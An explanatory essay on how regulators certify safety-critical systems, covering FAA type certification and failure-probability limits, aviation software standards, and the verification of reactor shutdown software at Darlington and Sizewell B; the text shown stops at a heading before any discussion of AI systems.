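# How developers of aircraft, reactors and AI systems prove safety to an authority that challenges them

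## How an authority approves a dangerous machine

In safety certification, a public authority decides whether a developer may put a dangerous machine into use. Aircraft, nuclear reactors and many medical devices need it. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby describes every form of certification as a process in which the authority scrutinizes the developer's argument. The developer makes claims about safety, supplies evidence about the machine or how engineers built it, and explains why the evidence supports the claims. The authority then looks for anything the developer has missed.

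Large airliners are a good first case because the rules, the probabilities and the division of labour are public. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, applies for a type certificate, which approves the design of a model. Building the aircraft requires a separate production approval. A manufacturer that wants both authorities to accept its design must meet both sets of rules where they differ, or get an exception from one of them.

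### From application to type certificate

American officials follow an internal FAA order, *Type Certification* (2023). Before applying, a company briefs them on the design and points out anything novel. It must then submit a certification plan with its application. In the plan, the company proposes which rules apply, explains how it will show compliance (by ground test, flight test, analysis or comparison with an approved design), lists the test articles, and names the engineers who would make some findings on the FAA's behalf. Officials should reject the application if the plan suggests that the company has not understood the scope of the work.

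Early in the project, the FAA sets the certification basis, the list of rules that this design has to meet. The application date determines which version of each rule applies. Once the applicant agrees to the list, the FAA commits to not imposing new policy on the project unless it has already ordered other projects to correct the same unsafe feature.

When the standard rules don't fit a new design, the FAA can adjust them in several ways. If the design has a feature the rules don't cover, the FAA writes a special condition, an extra rule for that design alone, and normally publishes the draft for public comment. A special condition must set the same level of safety as the existing rules. If a design doesn't literally comply with a rule but makes up for it in another way, the FAA can record a finding of equivalent safety. The FAA can also grant an exemption from a rule if doing so benefits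 the public and does not reduce safety.

Special conditions sometimes become general rules. In the 1980s, makers of small aircraft needed them to use composite materials for primary structure, until the FAA added composites to its ordinary rules in 1993. The FAA still imposes special conditions on developers of electric air taxis, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* describes. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), manufacturers complained at a congressional hearing in December 2025 that novel designs lacked clear certification standards, and the chairman observed that nobody yet had a type certificate for such an aircraft.

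Significant disagreements between the FAA and the applicant are recorded in issue papers. Each paper tracks a technical, regulatory or administrative question until the two sides resolve it, and the project manager collects the papers in an issues book. The FAA (2010) explained that a formal process was needed because, without one, many disputes had come to light only late in a programme.

The applicant also needs a means of compliance for each rule, which is an agreed method of showing that the design meets it. The FAA publishes acceptable methods in advisory circulars, which are not binding. An applicant may propose another method, and an applicant who follows the published one may still have to supply more evidence if the FAA learns that the result would break the rule.

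The applicant then *shows* that the design complies with the requirements, and the FAA *finds* whether it does. The applicant first checks every test article against the drawings, because testing a part that departs from the design proves little about the design. It then runs the tests and analyses and submits reports. FAA engineers review the data, inspectors check the parts that matter most to a test result, and certification flight tests follow the company's own. A board of FAA managers holds a final meeting with the applicant, and the agency issues the type certificate with a data sheet that records the certification basis.

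The FAA treats a type certificate as open to correction after it is issued. If an unsafe condition appears in service, the agency can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change every affected aircraft. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) counted 1,809 directives between 2013 and 2017, or about one a day. Directives also cover engines, propellers and decades-old models, so the count does not measure how often the approval of a new airliner went wrong.

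### Burden of proof and shared work

FAA certification is adversarial in the sense that the applicant has to prove that a design complies. The FAA can withhold the certificate because of a gap in the proof, without having to prove that the design is dangerous. In its main guidance on safety analysis, the advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), the FAA asks applicants to identify and justify every assumption, data source and analytical technique. An applicant who cannot validate a critical assumption has to build extra margin into the design or the analysis, or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, had pressed for this guidance where designs use new technology.

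Much of the work is still cooperative. The applicant helps to draft its own special conditions, and the two sides can sign a standing agreement on how they will work together and hold each other accountable. Above all, the FAA authorises engineers, often the applicant's own employees, to make many of the compliance findings in its name. It says it delegates this work because heavy workloads limit its own staff to a small fraction of certification activity. It keeps some matters for itself, including special conditions, findings of equivalent safety and anything critical to the safety of the product. Officials choose which delegated findings to review, and under the order they must not reveal the choice to the applicant or the delegates. In a guide written with industry, the FAA looks forward to progressively less direct involvement. But after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and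 2019, the FAA delegated none of the findings on the redesign of the software involved.

### Grades of failure

For most systems on a large aircraft, the central rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The applicant begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or worked incorrectly. A failure condition is the resulting effect on the aircraft and the people in or around it, whether one failure or several caused it. The FAA grades these conditions by severity and requires the more severe ones to be rarer.

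| Grade | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
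| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion |

The figures are averages per flight hour. An engineer normally takes the probability that the condition occurs on a flight of typical length and divides it by the length in hours. The limits are approximate because failure data for components are imprecise. For the two strictest grades, the FAA can accept a result within a factor of three of the limit. For minor conditions, the applicant doesn't have to calculate anything.

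A low probability is not enough for failures graded catastrophic, because the single-failure rule also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. Designers must assume that any one part or connection will fail on any one flight. If a valve's failure alone would bring the aircraft down, the design needs some other protection, even if the valve fails only once in a trillion hours. The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would rule them out, but applicants can't use probabilities to argue for it.

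"Single" has a wide meaning here. It includes any group of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent, so two pumps count as one if the same leak would disable both. The retired certification engineer Frank McCormick and a group at NASA give examples of such common-cause failures: McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, mention an airliner whose four generator control devices sat close together below a galley sink. The sink overflowed and ruined all four. They also point out that contaminated fuel stops every engine, however many the aircraft has, and that debris from one bursting engine can disable parallel hydraulic systems. (The FAA deals with bursting engines under a separate rule.)

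A hidden failure, such as a backup that has been broken for months without anyone knowing, can leave an aircraft one failure away from a catastrophe. Until recently, the rules did not prevent the certification of a design with this weakness. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September 26, 2024, requires applicants to limit the probability of a catastrophe caused by only two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. Under the companion circular, applicants should first remove hidden failures where practical, then shorten the time one could go unnoticed.

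Suppose a backup valve sticks once in 100,000 flight hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours. The chance that it is stuck at a given moment is then at most 100/100,000, or 1 in 1,000. For the combined probability to stay at one in a billion, the main valve can fail no more than about once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the main valve fails ten times as often, the backup can be stuck only 1 time in 10,000, so mechanics have to check it every ten hours.

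### Where one in a billion comes from

British officials derived the figure during the certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA retells their reasoning in an appendix to the circular:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
2. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. The new aircraft should do better than that, so all its system-related catastrophes together should have a probability below 10⁻⁷ per hour.
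3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total proved impractical. They assumed instead that an airliner has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

Rushby derives the same number in a second way. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten catastrophic failure conditions. If not even one such failure is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each condition can have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour.

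Neither route rests on measurements of a modern airliner, and the second is out of date. Production runs now reach into the thousands, as Rushby notes, and aircraft fly more hours and serve longer. A fleet of 5,000 with the same yearly use would fly roughly 500 million hours. A hundred failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would produce about fifty catastrophes in that time, which nobody would accept. Actual safety records are much better than this, so the figure cannot be the main reason for them.

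The FAA more or less agrees. It does not treat one in a billion as a target for accident rates, and it keeps the figure because combining numbers, engineering judgement and design against single failures has worked in service. An applicant who calculates that probability for a failure condition has still not complied if experience shows that the condition can occur.

### Four kinds of evidence

Engineers calculate the probability of combined failures with a fault tree, which starts from an outcome such as the loss of all hydraulic power and works down to the part failures that could cause it. If two pumps each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing on a one-hour flight, the probability of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰, provided they fail independently. But the calculation cannot show that they do, and a tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. The FAA therefore expects separate studies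 of which parts sit close together in each zone of the aircraft, of outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and of design or maintenance mistakes that could affect several parts at once.

Tests on real equipment reveal some of the problems that engineers did not anticipate. A laboratory may expose an electronic unit to vibration, heat and fluids before anyone installs it, and pilots later fly the complete aircraft to the limits of its approved speeds. But the results cover only the conditions tested, and no test can run long enough to measure a failure expected once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Nuclear regulators faced the same limit on testing when they assessed the computers that shut down reactors.

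The applicant uses a simulator to test situations that are too dangerous to try in flight. For example, a crew may lose several instruments in cloud shortly after take-off, while engineers record whether the pilots recognise the failure and how long they take to respond. The trial cannot show that the simulator models the aircraft correctly, or that a tired crew on a routine night flight would react as the test crew did. The FAA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible, so it asks whether pilots can reasonably manage the task.

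Root-cause analysis starts after a failure has happened. In the case of the flooded generator controls, four devices failed because of one sink and one choice about where to mount them. A designer who knows this can look for electronics below plumbing on other aircraft. McCormick and colleagues credit much of aviation's safety to such investigations, and to manufacturers' willingness to help with them and to let investigators publish flight-recorder data. But finding one cause does not show that no others remain, and a new design may have few past failures to learn from.

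### Software and the aim of correctness

Software fits the table of probabilities poorly. A pump wears out, and engineers can count how often similar pumps have failed. A software fault is a mistake present in every copy from the first day, and it takes effect whenever certain inputs trigger it, so three computers running the same program can all fail at the same instant. McCormick and colleagues note that even programs written by separate teams are not guaranteed to fail independently.

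The aviation industry uses design assurance, which the FAA calls "development assurance". It requires developers to specify, build and check a system in a disciplined way, with stricter requirements where failure would be worse. Three industry documents, all recognised by the FAA, cover this work for airliners. ARP4761 covers safety analysis, including hazard assessments and fault trees. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, in which engineers turn the hazards into requirements. DO-178C covers the software, which programmers must build to meet those requirements.

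DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E. Its predecessor DO-178B, which Rushby analysed, had 66 objectives. All 66 applied at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. People outside the development team had to carry out some of the checks.

One level A objective, for example, requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. If a program deploys the thrust reversers only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has moved a lever, testers have to show this for both conditions. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination. Testers have to derive the tests from the written requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

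These objectives all concern correctness, meaning agreement between the program and its requirements. A program can pass every check in DO-178C and still do the wrong thing if that is what its requirements specify. Engineers working under ARP4754 and ARP4761 assess whether the requirements themselves are safe.

There is a puzzle in this, which Rushby calls a conundrum. The table permits a certain *rate* of failure for each grade, while the software levels only ask for more evidence of *correctness*. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower rate? Rushby takes up an answer from the software researchers Antonia Bertolino, Lorenzo Strigini and Bev Littlewood: the real claim about such software is that it contains no faults at all, and more assurance makes this more probable. Let *p* be the probability that a program is free of faults, and let *q* be its chance of failing on any one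 flight if it is not. The chance that it gets through *n* flights without failing is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. A program that very probably has no faults will therefore very probably run without failure for the whole life of the fleet, and no one has to test it for a billion hours. The weak point is *p*, because DO-178C gives no method for calculating it.

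The practical evidence for the approach is aviation's safety record. In 2011, seven years before the first 737 MAX accident, Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. He allowed that the standard may deserve the credit, but he also pointed to the industry's few, experienced companies, its slowly changing designs, and its habit of investigating every incident. The record does not show how much each factor contributed, so it is a doubtful guide for industries that adopt the standard without the other factors.

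### Standards, safety cases and behaviour that nobody can list

DO-178C is an example of approval by standards. The applicant produces the evidence the standard requires, and the authority checks that it is complete. The alternative is approval by safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The applicant chooses the methods, within limits the authority sets, and must explain why the evidence supports the claim.

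Rushby regards a standard as a kind of general safety case whose argument nobody wrote down. The committee that wrote the standard must have debated why each objective matters, but applicants see only the objectives. For example, the obvious purpose of the test rule for the thrust reversers is thorough testing. The rule also forces engineers to write detailed requirements, because tests based on vague ones will not reach every branch of the code, and it exposes code that no requirement calls for. An applicant who proposed another thorough way of testing could achieve the first purpose but not the other two.

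Safety cases avoid this problem and adapt more easily to new designs, but they depend more on the skill and honesty of one applicant. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. Standards draw on the experience of a whole industry and set a minimum for everyone's work, but they change slowly and can miss a hazard specific to one design. Slow standards are workable for airliner software because airliners are much alike.

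Either approach is easiest when a system has enumerable behaviour, meaning that its developers can list all the relevant cases before use or cover them with a proof. Simple systems meet this condition, and engineers can test them exhaustively. According to the FAA, exhaustive testing may fail for complex systems because there are too many tests to run, or because nobody can determine all the states that a system and those around it can enter. Design assurance avoids much of this problem, because engineers can check a program against a finite list of written requirements even when they cannot test every input.

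This can work even when a system is complex inside. The FAA's example is a device that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software is complex, but it can fail in only a few ways that matter to the aircraft: it can give a false alert, mislead the crew, or stop predicting. Engineers can assess each failure without listing every state of the program.

No such short list exists for a pilot. McCormick and colleagues argue that automation that takes over a critical decision must supply everything the human contributed to safety in that role, including a sound response to events nobody foresaw or planned for. An applicant can write a requirement for each emergency its engineers can name, but for the others it has no case to test and no requirement to check the code against.

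## Computers that shut down nuclear reactors: Darlington and Sizewell B

The computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor has a much narrower job than a pilot. Many times a second, it reads sensors in the plant and determines whether to stop the nuclear reaction. If its hardware fails, stopping the reaction is usually the safe choice. In the late 1980s, Canada's nuclear regulator would not accept a shutdown program that its developers had tested at length, even though such programs look easier to test than most critical software. A few years later, Britain's regulator demanded several kinds of evidence for a much larger shutdown program.

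The Canadian program was for the Darlington Nuclear Generating Station, a four-reactor plant east of Toronto. The applicant was Ontario Hydro, a provincially owned utility. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a federal company, developed the shutdown systems, and the authority was the Atomic Energy Control Board. Each reactor has two shutdown systems, independent of each other and of the computers that control the plant during normal operation. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid through eight nozzles. Each system has three channels, with separate sensors and computers, and acts when two of the three signal a shutdown.

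The shutdown systems at Darlington were the first in Canada to leave the decision to shut down entirely to software. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports what the developers and the regulator said in interviews in 1992. Ontario Hydro had expected computers to save one million Canadian dollars, make late changes easier and give operators better displays.

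### Why the tests did not persuade the regulator

In June 1982 the board told Ontario Hydro that it did not object in principle to computers, but that the system should stay as simple as earlier designs. The board first complained about procedure. A 1985 audit found that the developers had sometimes departed from their own plan, and the board objected that they had started coding before the specification was issued. By March 1987 the board had found discrepancies in the documents and could not tell whether the software carried out its requirements. It warned that these problems might delay the licence.

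That year the board hired the computer scientist David Parnas. He concluded that the software was not good enough for a safety-critical job, and that its documentation was too poor for a reviewer to tell whether it was safe. In December Ontario Hydro held a meeting to explain Parnas's "misconceptions" to him. Its engineers argued that the code had a good history, that nobody had found a safety problem in it, and that it copied the logic of the hardware system at the Bruce nuclear station. They thought rewriting it would only introduce new mistakes.

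The board looked for other opinions. The software researcher Harlan Mills confirmed Parnas's findings, and nuclear software specialists in the United States, Britain, France and Germany advised that there might be a serious problem. In November 1988 Ontario Hydro concluded in an internal review that the program did not meet its original design standards. But the revised code that arrived a month later contained only minor changes.

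The developers had tested the program extensively, with at least one test for every statement in the functional specification. Asmis, who directed the regulator's division responsible for accepting such software, explains in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* why these tests were not enough for the regulator. If a reactor's containment building holds when engineers test it at 1.15 times its design pressure, they can conclude that it will hold at every lower pressure. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can give the right answer for two nearly identical inputs and the wrong one for an input between them. One misplaced punctuation mark in a million lines can change what the program does in ways nobody predicted.

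Duplicate computers and separately written programs offered no easy way out either, since, as on aircraft, they may not fail independently.

A large enough sample of random tests can support a modest claim about reliability, so Asmis is too harsh in calling software testing "purely anecdotal". But each Darlington shutdown system could be unavailable for no more than a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the board did not know how to measure a program's reliability. Regulators were used to mathematics in the rest of a nuclear safety analysis, where engineers describe the effects of a burst pipe with equations and calculate whether the containment can withstand them. Parnas convinced the board that engineers could analyse a program in a comparable way.

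By January 1989 the two sides had reached an impasse. The station was nearly ready to run, and a major rewrite would have delayed it. Parnas proposed that Ontario Hydro leave the code largely as it was and show mathematically that it did what the requirements specified and nothing more. Ontario Hydro accepted, and also hired Nancy Leveson, another computer scientist known for her concerns about software in dangerous machines. Her findings on the first shutdown system were close to the board's, although she thought the code could be reviewed and saw nothing wrong with copying a hardware design. A fault tree analysis of the software found no error that could endanger the plant, but it led to 42 changes. In *Parnas Tables*, the retired Ontario Hydro engineer Bill Kelly says the company had already tried a verification based on Leveson's method, but it did not satisfy the regulator.

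### Comparing two sets of tables

Parnas's method treats a program as a mathematical function. A line of code that sets *y* to the square root of *x* turns one set of values in the computer's memory into another. So does a sequence of lines, however many temporary variables it uses. An analyst can therefore describe a whole routine with a table that gives its outputs for every possible input and omits the temporary variables. If the requirements are in tables of the same form, a second analyst can check whether the routine's table agrees with them. Parnas, Asmis and Madey argue in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* that such systematic comparison makes software acceptable in many safety-critical roles.

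A requirement from 1989 shows how it works. Wassyng and Lawford, in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, print the original table, which covers five sensors and is hard to read. Reduced to one sensor, the rule is roughly that a channel trips (calls for a shutdown) when the reading falls below 2,745, and stays tripped until the reading rises above 2,795:

| Reading | State of the channel after this cycle |
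|---|---|
| Below 2,745 | Tripped |
| 2,745 to 2,795 | Same as before |
| Above 2,795 | Not tripped |

The gap between the two limits keeps the trip from switching on and off when a reading hovers near one value. Every table must pass two checks before use. Its rows must not overlap, or the program would have two instructions for one reading, and together they must cover every reading. Requirements written in English often fail the second check. For example, "trip below 2,745 and reset above 2,795" leaves the programmer to guess what happens in between.

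Now suppose, as an invented example, that a programmer had written these two lines of FORTRAN, in which `.LT.` means "less than" and `.GE.` means "greater than or equal to":

    IF (READNG .LT. 2745) TRIP = 1
    IF (READNG .GE. 2795) TRIP = 0

An analyst who has only the code works out what it does for each range of readings. Another analyst then lines up the results against the requirement, assuming that readings are whole numbers:

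| Reading | State before | Required state | State the code produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2,745 | Either | Tripped | Tripped |
| 2,745 to 2,794 | Either | Same as before | Same as before |
| Exactly 2,795 | Tripped | Tripped | **Not tripped** |
| Exactly 2,795 | Not tripped | Not tripped | Not tripped |
| Above 2,795 | Either | Not tripped | Not tripped |

The programmer should have written "greater than". Testers would notice the mistake only if they raised the reading to exactly 2,795 on a channel that had already tripped. The analyst finds it without running the program, because the comparison covers every reading.

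At Darlington, separate teams did these jobs. The first, led by an AECL engineer, turned the informal requirements into tables without referring to the existing code. The second derived tables from the code. The third compared the two sets of tables. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) stress in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* that the third team was completely independent of the second. This matters because an analyst who knows what a routine is supposed to do tends to read that purpose into the code.

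When tables did not match, Ontario Hydro's safety division decided whether the mismatch mattered, and programmers changed the code only if it did. An independent consultant then moderated a meeting with the board on the results. The board's reviewer, Richard Taylor, wrote many proofs of his own and questioned the company wherever his results differed.

Real routines were much harder than the example. Kelly shows one that averages the readings of several power detectors. Only 34 of its 433 lines execute, and the rest are comments and declarations. Its tables fill about 21 pages. Several of the 34 lines only check that the program is running its routines in the right order and that its counters are within range. Parnas thought some of the system's self-checking code was meaningless, and AECL eventually agreed to remove it.

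### What the check cost and what it found

Accounts of the program's size differ, mainly because some include comments, which made up most of it. The usual figures are 7,000 lines of FORTRAN for the first shutdown system, 13,000 lines of Pascal for the second, and 6,000 lines of assembly language across the two. When Craigen and colleagues asked for a count without comments, the total for the first system was 1,362 executable lines of FORTRAN and 1,185 of assembly language. Even so, the specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 three-inch binders.

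Ontario Hydro and AECL spent an estimated 35 person-years on the work. At its peak, 25 to 30 people worked on it with almost no software to help them beyond Microsoft Excel. The consultant Alan Wassyng came for six weeks and stayed for nearly ten months. Kelly remembers working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year.

Verification cost roughly 4 million Canadian dollars, about a quarter of the 16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly puts the cost of verification at 18 million or more, and in one place at upwards of 30 million, but seems to have reached these figures by roughly multiplying people, hours and rates. The lower figure fits the 35 person-years better, at a little over 110,000 dollars each. The delay may well have cost more than verification, even on Kelly's figures. Craigen and colleagues estimate that problems with the shutdown system held up the licence for at least two or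 three months, while interest payments ran at 20 million dollars a month. Parnas pointed out, though, that vibration and faulty bearings had also delayed the station.

The two sides never agreed about how serious the discrepancies were. Parnas said the review had found a major error, caused by ambiguous documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem. Kelly lists the claim that a coding error affected safety among "misconceptions". Craigen and colleagues, who heard both sides, conclude that safety was at issue in a few cases, and that engineers changed the code in those cases. It is fairly clear that a heavily tested program still contained errors, but much less clear whether any of them could have stopped the reactor from shutting down.

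Kelly concludes that the exercise brought "no increase in safety". He complains that it concentrated on whether the code met its requirements and neglected the compiler, the timing and the kernel (the small program that ran everything else). He is right that the compiler received less scrutiny than the handwritten code. Asmis explains that the regulator trusted the tools, including the compiler, that turned the program text into machine instructions, because they had worked well in service, and checked them only through testing. It kept the mathematical inspection for the handwritten code, where it expected most of the mistakes.

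But the check also served to give the board a reason to license the station, which Kelly's verdict leaves out. Ontario Hydro bore the burden of proof, and before the check it could not meet that burden to the board's satisfaction. Even if the code had contained no errors, so that checking it made the station no safer, the board would have gained that reason.

### The conditional licence and the rewrite

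The board allowed the station to run at 1% power in November 1989, after the inspection of the first shutdown system. It allowed full power in February 1990, after the inspection of the second. In its letter of February 23, the board called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term". Ontario Hydro would have to propose a standard for the new version and then redesign the software. Meanwhile, the company could make no changes to the existing program.

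This looked perverse to some of the engineers who had just spent months proving the program correct. The board's reason was that their proof applied only to the exact text they had analysed. If a programmer changed one routine, other routines that used its results might behave differently, and the structure of the code did not show how far the effects would spread. The board feared that it would have to repeat the whole verification after every change.

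For its part, Ontario Hydro complained that the ground rules had changed during the design. The board had first relied on a Canadian quality assurance standard, then on a 1986 international standard for reactor software, and finally on a method that Parnas and the engineers were still working out as they used it. American aircraft manufacturers have some protection against such changes because the FAA fixes the certification basis early in a project. The Canadian board could hardly have done the same in 1982, when there was no agreed standard for such software.

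The company and AECL wrote one after 1990. Lawford, Froebel and Moum (2001) quote its first principle, which requires developers to document the behaviour of software with mathematical functions. The new design also used information hiding, a technique Parnas proposed years earlier. Engineers list what is likely to change, such as a sensor or a trip limit, and confine each item to a single module, so that a later change affects as little of the program as possible. The designers also specified many constants as ranges, so that nobody had to verify the program again if an operator later moved a limit within its range.

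The rewritten first system had about 60 modules and 40,000 lines, including comments, with 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Its developers checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, which replaced one very large comparison with two smaller ones. They used an automated theorem prover for part of the first step. The second step was surprisingly easy because programmers had written most of the code directly from the tables.

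Some of the improvements simply made the tables easier to read. The nuclear engineers who had to approve the requirements found the 1989 tables nearly unreadable. They accepted the new tables after somebody rotated them so that they read from left to right, and replaced some of the symbols with ordinary phrases defined exactly elsewhere.

Mathematical notation still left some ambiguity. Wassyng and Lawford describe a rule about how often the program had to update certain values. One group thought the rule set no limit for one kind of internal calculation, while another thought it allowed no delay. Both groups cited the document's precision to defend their reading, and the designers built something quite different from what the verifiers expected.

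Before approving the rewrite, the board inspected the process and then followed one "slice" of the program from requirements to code, rather than examining everything as it had before. The developers could not tell in advance which slice it would choose. The FAA similarly keeps secret which of its delegates' findings it will review. Wassyng and colleagues consider the slice an excellent model for certification in general, although Wassyng helped develop these methods and is not neutral. A slice is a sample, so it is evidence about the rest of the program only if the developers worked in the same way throughout.

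### Sizewell B

Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate faced the same problem on a larger scale at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on England's east coast. Nuclear Electric was the applicant, and the American company Westinghouse supplied the software for the primary protection system, which shuts down the reactor and starts its emergency equipment. The program was about 100,000 lines long.

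In 1989 a member of parliament asked whether it was wise to rely solely on computers for the safety of the reactor. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the minister replied that the reactor would also have a secondary protection system without computers. The computers would protect against all faults, and the secondary system would cover the more likely ones.

This division of labour makes sense because frequent faults give the computers more chances to fail. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 years and the computers fail to respond once in 1,000 times. The reactor would go unprotected about once in 10,000 years. Adding a backup that also fails once in 1,000 times, independently of the computers, would reduce this to about once in 10 million years. For a fault that occurs only once in 10,000 years, the computers alone would achieve the same rate.

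The calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. At Darlington both shutdown systems ran on software. They used different computers and programming languages, but their programmers could still have misunderstood the same requirement. A backup without software cannot share a programming error, although its designers could also have worked from a mistaken requirement. Engineers now configure some chips by writing code, which has blurred the line between hardware and software. In its guide *Computer Based Safety Systems*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its assessors to treat these chips the same way as software.

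Even with the backup, Nuclear Electric had to prove that the computers were safe. In October 1991 a minister told Parliament that the inspectorate would not let the software operate until the company had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards. It had also published its requirements, a step that would have helped Ontario Hydro at Darlington. By then the inspectorate had been exchanging information with regulators in Canada, France and the United States for several years (Hansard, 1992).

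*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the part of the independent assessment that used a tool called MALPAS. Static analysis means examining a program without running it, and "retrospective" means that, as at Darlington, the analysts started after the programmers had written the code. MALPAS can work out how a routine's outputs depend on its inputs along each path through the code, and compare the result with a mathematical specification. It automated part of what the Canadian teams had done by hand.

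Automated analysis tools of this kind had limits, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), which reports the conclusions of a group that studied safety-critical computer systems for Britain's nuclear safety advisers. Most of the Sizewell B program was in PL/M-86, an Intel programming language. The tools could handle only some features of a language, so analysts often had to translate a program first, which was slow and could introduce errors. The tools were also designed for programs that did one thing at a time. Analysing even very simple processes running side by side took a great deal of work by hand.

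Nuclear Electric also dealt with the gap between source code and the installed program, which Kelly had complained about in Canada. Programmers write source code, but the computer runs machine instructions that a compiler produces from it, and at Sizewell B those instructions were stored in memory chips. A proof about the source code doesn't show that the installed program is correct, because the compiler may have made a mistake or somebody may have installed the wrong version. Ward cites a 1992 paper by two Nuclear Electric engineers, D. J. Pavey and L. A. Winsborrow, on demonstrating that the contents of the chips were equivalent to the source code. The general idea is to work backwards from the installed instructions and check that they match the source, so that nobody has to trust the compiler.

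After a meeting with Nuclear Electric, the British Computer Society published an open letter with seven recommendations, including a better backup system. The Independent reported that the society thought it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The society also pointed to gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so some errors might remain. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate answered that the letter raised no safety issues beyond those already being addressed.

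The society's concern about size was reasonable, because every extra line can contain a mistake. The study group later advised designers of such systems to avoid unnecessary functions and to isolate the most critical ones from the rest. But the objection did not show that the program was too unreliable for its job, because the backup lowered the reliability that the safety case required of it. Random tests can provide some of the numerical evidence that a program meets such a requirement.

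MALPAS is still in use. In April 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to use it to check the protection software of Hinkley Point C, two newer British reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reported that the check had to come before any nuclear fuel was loaded.

### What random tests can prove

A protection system rarely has to act, so the important measure of its reliability is the probability that it fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when the plant needs it. Testers can estimate this probability by simulating demands, chosen at random in the proportions expected in real operation, and counting the failures.

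Suppose that the true probability of failure on a demand is *p*. The chance that the system passes *n* independent tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To support the claim that *p* is below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, testers need enough consecutive successes that a system with *p* equal to 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 1% chance of producing them. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.01 gives *n* ≈ 4,600 tests. For any small limit on *p*, the number of tests needed for 99% confidence is about 4.6 divided by that limit.

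| Claim to support at 99% confidence | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 1,000 demands | About 4,600 demands |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 demands | About 46,000 demands |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | About 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years |

If each simulated demand takes a minute, testing the first claim takes a little over three days of continuous running, and testing the second takes about a month. The third is the aviation standard for catastrophic failures. Rushby says nuclear protection systems typically rely on extensive random testing to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

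Even the easier claims rest on assumptions that testers have to defend. If real emergencies differ from the simulated ones, the result applies only to the simulations. The program must also stay the same during testing. If a programmer repairs a fault after a failed test, the earlier successes belong to a different program, and strictly speaking the count of successful tests starts again.

Shutdown computers are also difficult to test because they carry some information from one cycle to the next, so their response can depend on the plant's history as well as the current readings. The Darlington testers therefore fed in random sequences of readings over time. There was a debate about whether to restart the program periodically, which would clear its memory and limit the length of history the tests had to cover. Parnas cited the Patriot missile system, which failed with fatal results during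 the 1991 Gulf War after operators had not restarted its software. The Darlington engineers did introduce some restarts.

Finally, a test reveals a failure only if somebody recognises the wrong answer. Parnas once asked to see the result of a test that had been running at the Darlington site for months and found a discrepancy in it. Staff were processing the results by hand and had fallen several months behind. Until somebody notices a failure, the calculation counts it as a success and so overstates the system's reliability.

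### Ways round the arithmetic

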